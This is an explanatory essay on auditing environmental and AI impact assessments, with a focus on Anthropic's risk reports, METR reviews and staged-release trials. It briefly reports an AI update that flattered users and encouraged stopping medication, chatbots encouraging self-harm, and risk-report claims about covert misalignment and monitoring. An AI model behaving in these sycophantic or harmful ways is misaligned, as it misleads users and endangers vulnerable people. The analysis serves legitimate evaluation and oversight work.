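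Wood, Dipper and Jones found only six impacts that nobody had predicted across 28 British projects, and the American audit also found few surprises. Consultants seem to be fairly good at listing what could go wrong, even if they are poor at predicting how severe it will be. The list alone may be useful to people who live next to the site.

Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, studied environmental impact statements for oil and gas projects in the western United States. They found that the predicted damage fell between the first version and the final decision, mostly between the draft and final statements. It fell more when the agency had considered a wider range of alternatives. They judged that other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, could explain some of the improvement but not all of it.

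This is decent evidence that project plans change. But it's a before-after comparison, and a developer who expects to bargain has a reason to propose a bigger project than it wants. The link with alternatives could also have another cause, since agencies may consider more options when a project is controversial and already under pressure to shrink. The reductions were also in predicted damage, and after what happened at the mines, any reduction that depends on mitigation deserves some suspicion until somebody measures it.

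Public comment also seems to have an effect. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (2025) covers 108 American impact statement processes over 22 years and finds that comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of cases. Consultation looks less effective in Singh and colleagues' sample, where consultants most often recorded local people's concerns without following up, or replied at a meeting that gave people no further influence on the project. Business groups took part in 88 percent of cases and community organizations in 51 percent. Only the New Zealand statements specified that outside groups had directly shaped the findings of significance. In five of the seven statements there, Maori teams assessed the effects on their own cultural values.

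Opponents can also challenge a statement in court. According to NEPA Navigator, a website about the law's effects, federal courts issued more than 1,800 opinions on NEPA claims from 2013 to 2022. An agency that expects a lawsuit has a reason to study the damage properly or avoid causing it. But lawsuits can also delay projects that would protect the environment. One of the site's examples is a long legal dispute over a plan to thin and burn undergrowth in a Californian forest to prevent wildfires.

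Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025) says it is perhaps naive to think that officials choose a better option once an assessment shows them damage they had overlooked, because NEPA was passed partly because of a belief that agencies didn't much care about the environment. If that belief was right, lawsuits and public pressure may influence decisions more than the forecasts do.

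No study seems to have estimated whether impact assessment leaves the environment better off than it would otherwise have been. *Effectiveness in NEPA decision making: in search of evidence and theory*, a 2019 review, still treated whether and why the process works as an open question, nearly 50 years after it began. Part of the difficulty is that NEPA's aims, which include "productive and enjoyable harmony between man and his environment", are hard to measure and highly contested, as Emerson notes.

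There is also no comparison group, because NEPA applied to the whole federal government from the start, much as ChatGPT reached every occupation at once. Projects that get a full statement are bigger and more damaging than those that get a short one, so comparing the two would make full assessment look harmful. Researchers could compare projects just above and just below a size at which the law requires a full assessment, but developers can shrink a project to stay below the threshold. A government could instead randomly assign borderline projects to a full or a short statement, then measure the effects on rivers.

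## Impact assessments that AI developers and deployers write themselves

In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed that public agencies assess systems such as risk scores and teacher-evaluation software before buying them. They modeled the assessments on environmental impact statements, which were then nearly 50 years old. They conceded that American environmental impact statements hadn't solved environmental problems, but noted that people credit them with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public.

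Under the proposal, an agency would publish its assessment for public comment before signing a contract. Anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could complain to an oversight body and then go to court. Outside researchers would get access to the system once it was in use, and the agency would renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. The proposal handled follow-up better than American environmental law does, although an agency could renew its assessment without checking whether the earlier predictions had come true.

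The idea spread quickly, but governments and companies mostly adopted the assessment document without the other parts. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* lists a Canadian checklist for federal agencies, human rights assessments that Facebook and Google commissioned, and a failed 2019 bill in the US Congress that would have made large companies assess their systems.

The biggest omission was the right to sue. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) explain in *A relationship and not a thing* that opponents of an American dam or highway usually sue the agency that accepted the environmental assessment, not the developer. They can argue that the agency ignored an impact, used a poor method or should have chosen a less harmful design, and they don't have to prove as direct an injury as they would in a suit against a company. People harmed by an algorithm can't sue this way. American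 courts generally require a concrete injury that has happened or is about to, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software was involved. If a company publishes an assessment that no agency has to approve, there is no official decision to challenge.

Public comment has mostly disappeared from AI impact assessments too. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) notes that American agencies had to respond to every comment on an environmental impact statement, even irrelevant ones. One project in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments.

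### Three kinds of assessment now in use

| | Canadian federal agencies | Large online platforms in the EU | Anthropic, an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The agency that wants the system | The platform | The developer |
| Content | A scored questionnaire about risks and safeguards | Risks to rights, elections, health and children, and measures against them | Arguments about a few catastrophic risks |
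| Outside check | A peer reviewer, except for the lowest-risk systems | An auditor whom the platform pays, and the European Commission | Reviewers who agree terms with the company |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, without confidential parts | Yes, with redactions |

In Canada, officials answer a questionnaire that places a system on one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter rules. The answers earn points for risk and, separately, for safeguards. If a system gets at least 80 percent of the safeguard points, its risk score drops by 15 percent. A system with 55 percent of the possible risk points would normally be on level III, where a person must make the final decision. With enough safeguard points, it falls to level II, where the software can decide alone.

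Mehta and colleagues examined one completed Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews, and found that the questions on mitigation covered only whether the agency had documented processes for dealing with unexpected impacts. An agency can answer yes without any evidence that its process works. This resembles the environmental statements whose writers judged that mitigation would take care of 95 percent of the significant impacts.

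The same assessment consisted largely of yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the stakes were very high. It did not describe in detail how the designers expected the system to behave, so nobody could later compare their expectations with the results. Mehta and colleagues suspect that the process may work mainly as a rubber stamp. One form is weak evidence for that, but the lack of forecasts is a problem with the questionnaire itself.

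Free-text answers are not necessarily informative. China requires companies to describe their algorithms and the risks in short written responses. Mehta and colleagues report that two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, read the partly published filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The two researchers thought that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the filing said.

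Filling in an impact assessment may still change what people worry about. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 university students play the staff of a company that had developed a realistic video chatbot. Working in small teams for one class, the students filled in the Canadian questionnaire, an American government one or Microsoft's. Afterwards, half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent to protect. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5.

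This is a before-after comparison, so talking with classmates for an hour might have had the same effect without a form. The differences between the forms are more informative. Five students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and nobody with another template did. Only the American government's form asked about children, and several students who used it began to worry about them. The questions on a form therefore seem to influence which harms people notice. That is useful if the questions are good, but it makes it risky for a company to write its own.

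The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those from their recommendation algorithms. They must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company that fails to comply up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

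The platform also hires an auditor to check each year whether it has met these duties. The Act bars fees that depend on the result, and an auditor can't work for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Gujarat had a stricter limit of three years, but auditors whom the factories chose and paid still left out most violations. The European audits may well be better, since platforms differ from factories in many ways, but their auditors have much the same financial incentive.

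Platforms published their first reports in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of European campaign groups, complained that the companies had supplied too little data to judge whether their safeguards worked. The audits don't solve this problem, because an auditor can confirm that a platform assessed the risk to teenagers' mental health without having to estimate how many teenagers the platform made worse off.

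The EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using them. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. These deployers must describe whom the system could affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a national authority. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems until as late as December 2027. It is therefore too early to compare these assessments with the systems' actual effects.

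Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework. Each report covers what the models can do, how they could cause a catastrophe, what the company does to prevent it and how much risk remains. It explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. A new report appears every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

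Before publishing its reports, Anthropic removes text that could help people misuse the models or that is commercially sensitive. It gives the full version to an internal team whose job is to challenge the analysis. The reports concentrate on what Anthropic calls "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks", such as help with biological weapons. They do not cover loneliness, lost jobs or higher prices, and the company deals with other harms through its usage rules and separate research.

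Within that scope, the reports contain more than a company would need to look good. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, began as a sceptic but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot of new information it didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming. His approval depends on the assumption that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst of it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's implications for security, describes an eleven-month gap in the software that screens for chemical and biological weapons requests. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its view of the past risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but it had misjudged its own safeguards for most of a year, even though it was the party best placed to assess them.

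### Which claims could turn out to be false

A prediction can be audited only if some result would count against it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test case because its section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend) rests on eight numbered claims, which the table paraphrases.

| Claim | Could later evidence show it was false? |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Yes, if a later test or incident reveals them |
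| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Hardly, because an improbable disaster can still happen |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found is very unlikely | Yes, if somebody finds it, but failing to find it proves little |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Hardly, for the same reason as claim 2 |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Partly, because staff can attack the safeguards and see whether they hold |
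| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Hardly, because "somewhat likely" fits either outcome |
| 7. The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Yes, if something happens that it left out |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Partly, because discovering such an attempt would count against it |

Most of these claims are about probability, so a single event can't refute them. If "very unlikely" means 5 percent, an honest and competent developer will still be wrong about once in 20 claims. Testing for overconfidence therefore takes many claims. Among 20 independent claims at 5 percent each, the expected number of failures is one, and the chance of four or more is only 1.6 percent, so four failures would be good evidence of overconfidence. But claims about the same few models aren't independent,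 and failures that stay hidden are left out of the count.

Anthropic isn't being evasive when it avoids firm predictions about a catastrophe that has never happened, because a careful person can't honestly make one. The factual statements supporting its claims are easier to check, such as how much of its models' activity it monitors and how often the monitoring catches a planted problem. An outsider with access could test these immediately.

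### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's report also covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. Its discussion of this risk includes a numerical claim, and an outside reviewer disputed the impression that the claim gave.

Anthropic's policy sets a warning threshold for this risk. The company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold in a year, by some measure of effective scale, the threshold is an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

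In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to the private version. It calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

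The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public statement may have accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would have thought the threshold was further away than the company did.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had done so, based on expected rather than observed progress.

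Faster research isn't a harm in itself. The threshold relies on a kind of before-after comparison between the company's current rate of progress and two baselines, its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and the rate it would otherwise expect now. More computing power or more staff could also have raised the rate, so the policy has a separate condition about the cause. Press reports dropped some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes the company as developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved reached that judgment about well-specified tasks.

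### How independent the outside reviews are

Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions either. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

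An earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assessed the misalignment claims under weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the data behind it. Anthropic could also have blocked publication. It didn't, and it removed nothing, but a veto makes favorable reviews weaker evidence in general, because if companies block the harshest reviews, the published ones will look better than the full set.

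Outside review seems to influence what companies write. METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. In its *Updated Review* (2026), METR objected that the report's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it. It also pointed out how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from the kind of survey Anthropic had used. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the exchange. By July, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for acceleration as well as one for full automation, though METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

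### Why a prevalence figure isn't an effect

Companies also publish estimates of how many of their users may be having a mental health crisis. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people.

This figure counts Y(1), the outcome with the system, so it is compatible with a harmful effect, a beneficial one or none. ChatGPT harmed none of the 560,000 people if they would all have had the same symptoms that week without it, and 56,000 if it brought on the symptoms in a tenth of them. It may also have calmed other people, who would be missing from the count because they showed no signs.

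Comparing 0.07 percent with the rate of psychosis in the general population wouldn't show how much harm ChatGPT causes. Its users aren't a random sample of the population, and a week of messages is very different from a psychiatric diagnosis. People can also be ill without revealing it to a chatbot, so the figure isn't an upper limit on the harm.

Detection errors matter a great deal when a condition is this rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged 5 of every 10,000 healthy users, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, more than two-thirds of the published figure. The company warned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly.

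The estimate is still useful for deciding how much to spend on safeguards, because a person in crisis needs a safe answer whether or not the chatbot caused the crisis. But a regulator can't use the estimate to determine whether fewer people would be in crisis without ChatGPT.

### What compliance data can't establish

Regulators often require companies to report incidents, and these reports can be mistaken for a measure of safety. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem using self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency. Several reports may describe the same crash, some information is unverified when it arrives, and companies differ in how much they learn about crashes. Above all, the data don't include exposure, such as miles driven, so a company with more cars may report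 more crashes even if its cars are safer.

Dividing by miles helps but may not be enough. Suppose that two companies' cars both crash once per million miles on quiet roads and five times per million miles in city centers. The first company does 90 percent of its driving on quiet roads, and the second does 10 percent. Their overall rates are

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6

crashes per million miles. The second company's cars appear more than three times as dangerous, though the two are equally safe on any given road.

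A chatbot company whose product attracts people in distress will also record more crises per user than one that sells a coding assistant, regardless of how either product affects its users. The solution is to compare similar groups under similar conditions. An early analysis of Waymo's driverless cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues regard this comparison as much stronger evidence than a count of incidents, provided that the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drove.

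Waymo's own researchers carried out that analysis, and outsiders could hardly have done it without the company's mileage records. Lin and colleagues see this as a general problem, because the people with the best data also have a stake in the result. They recommend that companies publish their definitions and methods and that outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

### The case for letting developers assess themselves

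The strongest argument for self-assessment is that insiders have the data. METR could calculate the 1.97 estimate only because Anthropic had already collected the data and let METR see it. An outside researcher using only public information would probably have needed months to produce a worse estimate, as happened with the German petrol stations.

Assessment can also prompt a company to fix something before release, when a causal study has nothing to measure. More of Johnson and Heidari's students suggested specific remedies after filling in a form, such as a way to check whether a recording was real. A legal duty to assess can have a larger effect. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later agreed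 to withdraw them from the EU permanently, without anyone having to prove that the app had harmed anyone.

Impact assessments can also cover harms that haven't happened yet. If there has never been an AI-assisted biological attack, no trial or difference-in-differences study can estimate how many people such attacks kill, and that data would become available only after an attack. A written argument about the risk may be hard to test, but without one, people would have to rely on an argument that nobody has written down. Researchers can test part of the argument, for example by giving a random subset of novices access to a model and comparing how well those with and without access plan a harmless laboratory task. This wouldn't measure how likely anyone is to attempt an attack.

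These points justify requiring assessments, but not relying on the developer's version alone. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, which gives it a reason not to find out. Publishing bad news can also hurt the company. If the school districts' account of Project Mercury is right and Meta's is wrong, Meta ran the right kind of study and stopped when it disliked the results.

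### How far the environmental findings apply

Vague predictions are as hard to check for AI systems as they were for roads and dams, and companies that pay their own auditors probably create similar incentives. Assessments in both fields also rely on untested mitigations. AI developers have less excuse for this, because they can attack their own safeguards before release and measure how often they fail, while a mining company can't test its water treatment at full scale until the mine exists.

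Environmental statements rarely considered combined effects, and such effects may be an even bigger problem for AI. If each petrol station in a small German market had honestly assessed its own pricing software while its competitor still set prices by hand, it would have predicted no harm to drivers. Separate assessments of each company's system can therefore miss harm that the systems cause together.

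The biggest difference is that companies can correct a mistake in software within days, while a badly placed dam may stand for a century. An inaccurate forecast therefore does less harm, as long as somebody notices the problem. But forecasts are also harder to audit, because a developer may replace a model before anyone has checked what its assessment predicted. METR's review of the July models appeared in November, which is fast for a review but slow for the industry. Withdrawing a system also doesn't always undo its effects. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, and fixing a chatbot doesn't return the savings a family lost to a scam.

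Software also keeps records, whereas missing data prevented many checks in the British environmental audit. An AI company's logs can record who used a system, when, and which version they had. But outsiders usually can't see those logs, and the logs rarely include outcomes such as a hospital visit or a lost job. They also contain nothing about people who never used the system, so a company that gives everyone access on the same day may have no comparison group, even if its record of use is complete.

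## Planning a release so that its harms can be measured

The British government advises its departments to plan, before releasing an AI system, how they will measure its effects. Its main text on the subject is *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the consultancy Frontier Economics wrote with the Department for Transport, according to Civil Service World's *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools*. The guidance supplements the Magenta Book, the government's evaluation manual. It covers AI in government and public services and doesn't bind private companies, but they can choose from the same evaluation designs when planning a release.

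### Choosing a design

Frontier Economics tells evaluators to consider an experiment first. Experiments are easier to run on software than on a new road, because the software's operator controls who can use it and when. The operator can randomly choose who gets access, or on what date. If everyone already has access, the operator can still randomly choose who gets encouragement to use the software, such as training or a reminder.

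Encouragement is useful after a full release but requires a very large trial. If a reminder raises use from 40 to 50 percent, the difference in outcomes between the groups is a tenth of the effect on users. The trial then needs about 100 times as many people as one in which everyone in one group used the system and no one in the other did.

When an experiment isn't feasible, evaluators can use a comparison group formed without random assignment. They can plan for one by staggering the release or setting a cutoff. For example, a department could use AI to screen only benefit claims above £10,000, then compare claims just above that amount with claims just below it. The comparison fails if claimants learn about the cutoff and lower their claims to avoid screening.

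Frontier Economics recommends a third approach, theory-based evaluation, when AI is introduced alongside other reforms, when nobody knows what it will change, or when evaluators need to know how it works and for whom. The evaluators write down the steps by which the system should produce its results, then collect evidence on each step. This can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, but it doesn't estimate their size.

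Whatever the design, the evaluators should list possible harms in advance. One suggested way to do this is a "pre-mortem", a meeting where staff assume the project has failed and propose reasons why.

For systems that change during a study, Frontier Economics recommends quick tests during the early release and a full evaluation afterwards, repeated at intervals. Evaluators should also report which model they tested. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a similar cycle, with A/B tests of each update between full evaluations.

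A/B tests alone could miss a harm that builds up gradually. Suppose each of ten updates adds 0.3 frauds per 1,000 users. Together they add 3 per 1,000, but detecting the effect of any single update would take more than 2 million people in each test group. A company can detect the combined increase by keeping a small random group on the original version and comparing everyone else with that group.

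### Four invented evaluations

Frontier Economics illustrates its advice with four hypothetical cases.

| System | Design | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags possible fraud in grant applications | Randomized trial among grant officers | Rejections and successful appeals |
| Language model that helps officials write briefings | Randomized early access | Time per briefing and its quality |
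| Chatbot on a government website | Theory-based | User satisfaction and calls to the help center |
| Device that warns doctors about patients with chronic lung disease | Difference-in-differences with matched patients | Flare-ups and hospital admissions |

The second case is a good model. Officials with the language model take 3 hours 15 minutes per briefing, and those without it take 4 hours 55 minutes. An independent expert scores a random selection of the briefings without knowing which involved AI, and finds that quality is about the same with and without it. The department then extends the release and repeats the trial with a larger group.

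In the fraud case, Frontier Economics is wrong to conclude that the software didn't lead officers to reject more legitimate applications. It bases this conclusion on the fact that applicants overturn the same share of rejections in both groups of officers. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the software reject 10 percent of them, or 2,000, and officers without it reject 5 percent, or 1,000. If applicants overturn 4 percent of the rejections in each group, they overturn 80 with the software and 40 without it, so the software doubles the number of known wrongful rejections. The equal shares suggest only that the extra rejections were about as accurate as the others.

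The chatbot case relies on a before-after comparison. The department had redesigned its website two months earlier, and the evaluators credit the chatbot with most of the improvement because satisfaction rose faster after its launch. They could have learned more by giving a random half of visitors the old chatbot for a few weeks. A fall in calls is also ambiguous, because people stop calling both when they get a good answer and when they believe a bad one.

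In the lung disease case, the evaluators arrive a year after the full release. The 300 medical practices in the pilot had volunteered, so a trial is no longer possible. The evaluators have to find similar patients elsewhere and rely on the assumption of parallel trends. Frontier Economics notes that a trial would have been technically feasible if someone had planned it from the start.

### What British departments have done since

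The government's published work on its own AI tools has often measured use and satisfaction. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes a pilot of a real chatbot much like the invented one. The team ran 99 usability tests, asked 15 people to keep diaries, analyzed 576 surveys and scored 419 conversations. These methods can help find where a chatbot fails, but they can't show whether its users would have been better off without it.

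The *AI coding assistant trial* measured productivity by asking government programmers how much time they thought they had saved. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, studied how Microsoft's Copilot affected its staff's efficiency, job satisfaction and quality of work (DWP, 2026). Measuring these outcomes wouldn't necessarily reveal harm to the people who claim benefits.

The UK government revised the Magenta Book in May 2026. UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) reports that it now recommends preregistering evaluations and sharing the code. A new annex covers "Test and Learn", in which a department adjusts a program through repeated small studies before evaluating its full impact. Few teams have finished a full impact evaluation for AI. J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook*, which covers AI in social programs, describes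 completed studies as "still scarce".

### Models that change and comparison groups that use AI

People who have run randomized studies of AI report two problems that drug researchers rarely face. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 of these people in mid-2025. Most had tested whether a language model helps people perform a task, often one relevant to biological or cyber attacks. The median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so we can learn little from the interviews about how companies run their own experiments.

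The first problem is that the model can change without warning. One interviewee's team designed a study around a public model, which then began refusing requests it had accepted before. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result applies to a product that changed during the study. If participants have different versions at the same time, they aren't all receiving the same treatment, which makes the result harder to interpret.

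The interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, or at least to label each version. A fixed version suits a short laboratory study but is less suitable for a public release, because a provider shouldn't leave a dangerous flaw in place for the sake of a study. For a public release, a dated record of every change is a better solution.

The second problem is that people in the comparison group can use a rival chatbot. Suppose 80 percent of the treatment group use AI, and 30 percent of the comparison group do too. The difference in outcomes between the groups is then only half of the effect on users (0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5). Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring their AI use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that people would admit to breaking the rules.

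Some researchers then exclude the rule-breakers. This is risky because people who turn to AI may be those who found the task hardest, and removing them would make the comparison group look more capable than it was. It is usually safer to keep everyone and divide the gap by 0.5, the same method used to convert an access effect into an effect on users.

One interviewee thought researchers were neglecting an easy opportunity. Companies often release products in phases anyway, so coordinating with academics is "not that expensive".

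### A release in four waves

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to remember earlier conversations and sometimes start new ones. The company hopes people will find this comforting. Critics fear that young people in crisis will confide in the chatbot instead of seeking help.

The country has 40 hospital regions, each with 250,000 people aged 15 to 34. A public lottery assigns the regions to four waves of ten, and a new wave gets the feature every three months. Each region gets the feature all at once because friends influence one another.

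The main outcome is the number of emergency hospital admissions for self-harm among residents aged 15 to 34. The national hospital register already records these admissions, and neither the company nor its users can influence how it does so. Counting all residents captures effects on people who don't use the chatbot and avoids having to link patients to accounts. Each wave's ten regions normally have about 1,000 such admissions a quarter.

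The company keeps an **exposure log** that records, for every account, the region, the date the feature became available, the days on which the person used it, the model version and any change to the safety filters. The log contains no messages. Each day the company sends a copy to an outside body so that nobody can later alter the log without detection.

Before the lottery, the researchers preregister their analysis by publishing the outcome they will measure, the age range and the method. They will compare the regions in each wave only with regions still waiting for the feature, using two years of earlier data as the baseline. To test whether chance could explain the result, they will recalculate it under thousands of other possible lottery draws. They will also run the analysis on admissions for appendicitis, which the feature can't plausibly affect. If those appear to rise too, something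 is wrong with the comparison.

**The rule for stopping.** An independent board checks the results after each of the first three quarters. If it used the normal threshold of 1.96 standard errors every time, the risk of at least one false alarm would rise from 5 to about 11 percent. A standard correction, the O'Brien-Fleming rule, demands much stronger evidence at the start:

| Quarter | Regions with the feature | Regions waiting | Standard errors needed to withdraw it | Approximate rise in admissions |
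|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 3.47 | 14% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 2.45 | 7% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | No comparison left | |

The percentages account only for chance variation in the number of admissions. Regions also differ for other reasons, so the true thresholds would be higher.

Waiting for a 14 percent rise in self-harm is hard to defend, so the board also has the weaker power to postpone the next wave whenever the estimated rise exceeds 1.64 standard errors, or about 6 percent in the first quarter. A false alarm then only delays that wave, and the delay preserves the comparison group. Without waiting for statistics, the board also reviews any case in which the chatbot appears to have encouraged someone to harm themselves.

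Over the first three quarters, the design has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of about 6.5 percent. If a fifth of young people use the feature and it affects nobody else, that overall rise means an increase of about a third among users. Even a well-planned nationwide release would therefore miss a moderate increase in an outcome this rare.

Suppose that a rival launches something similar, and the company shortens the gap between waves from three months to one. Each comparison then contains a third as many admissions, so the smallest rise that the design can reliably detect grows to about 11 percent, or more than 50 percent among users. The longest exposure that anyone can compare with no exposure falls from nine months to three. If the register takes six weeks to report, each new wave starts before the board has seen the results of the last one. Worse, the company might move its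 fastest-growing regions to the front of the line, so that the lottery no longer determines the order.

### Why outsiders need a record of the treatment

Meta's experiments around the 2020 American election show what can go wrong when the company controls the treatment. Outside academics designed the studies with Meta's researchers. In one, which Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, a random group of consenting Facebook users saw posts in chronological order for three months, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

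In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in the same journal that Meta had altered the usual feed with emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. Using a separate set of Meta's data, they estimated that the share of misinformation in users' feeds fell by at least 24 percent while the measures were in force.

Random assignment still made the comparison fair, because the changes weren't aimed at one group. But for part of the study, the comparison group had an unusually clean feed, so the experiment can't show how the time-ordered feed compares with the algorithm Facebook uses in normal times, which is what most readers wanted to know. Meta had announced some of the measures publicly, but readers didn't have a dated list of the changes alongside the results.

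Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The best solution is for outsiders to control the lottery and the log. If a company won't agree to that, a complete log at least lets outsiders work out later what they were comparing.

Without a log, researchers have to infer AI use from indirect evidence, as He and colleagues did when they studied software projects that adopted the Cursor editor. A settings file showed that somebody had tried Cursor, but not how many people used it, for how long or with which model. Nearly half of the adopting projects also had files suggesting that developers might have used other AI tools. When He and colleagues kept only projects where the people who had edited the Cursor settings wrote at least 80 percent of the changes, the harm to code quality looked larger, so the main estimates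 probably understate the effect of heavy use.

### How long to keep measuring

The same study shows why a short follow-up can mislead. The gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra complexity lasted. If every project had adopted Cursor within two months, no comparison group would have been left by the time the benefit faded, and nobody could have measured the lasting increase in complexity.

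The two effects may also be connected. He and colleagues estimate that more complex code slows later work, though complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed. It rose by much less, so they suspect that many developers also became frustrated and stopped using the tool. Separating these explanations would take a longer study that records developers' use of the tool.

In the four-wave release, the comparison ends after nine months. The company could extend it by withholding the feature from a random 1 percent of users everywhere for another two years. This would show whether people's use of the chatbot keeps growing and whether they become lonelier. It wouldn't measure effects on their friends, and researchers could study hospital admissions only by linking accounts to medical records.

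### Finding out which harms to study

User reports can reveal harms that nobody thought of when preregistering a study. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. Users complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI hadn't caught the problem in advance, and withdrew the update about a week later.

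This worked because the flaw was widespread and made for funny posts. A fault that affects only a few hundred patients is unlikely to go viral. Dai and colleagues therefore propose permanent reporting systems for particular AI products, modeled partly on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. That system received an unusual number of reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which prompted further research. Reports alone can't establish what caused a harm or how common it is.

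Incident databases can also point to harms worth studying. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate growth in harm from growth in use. They searched a public database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They then estimated the true numbers for the United States from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use:

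| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support over self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

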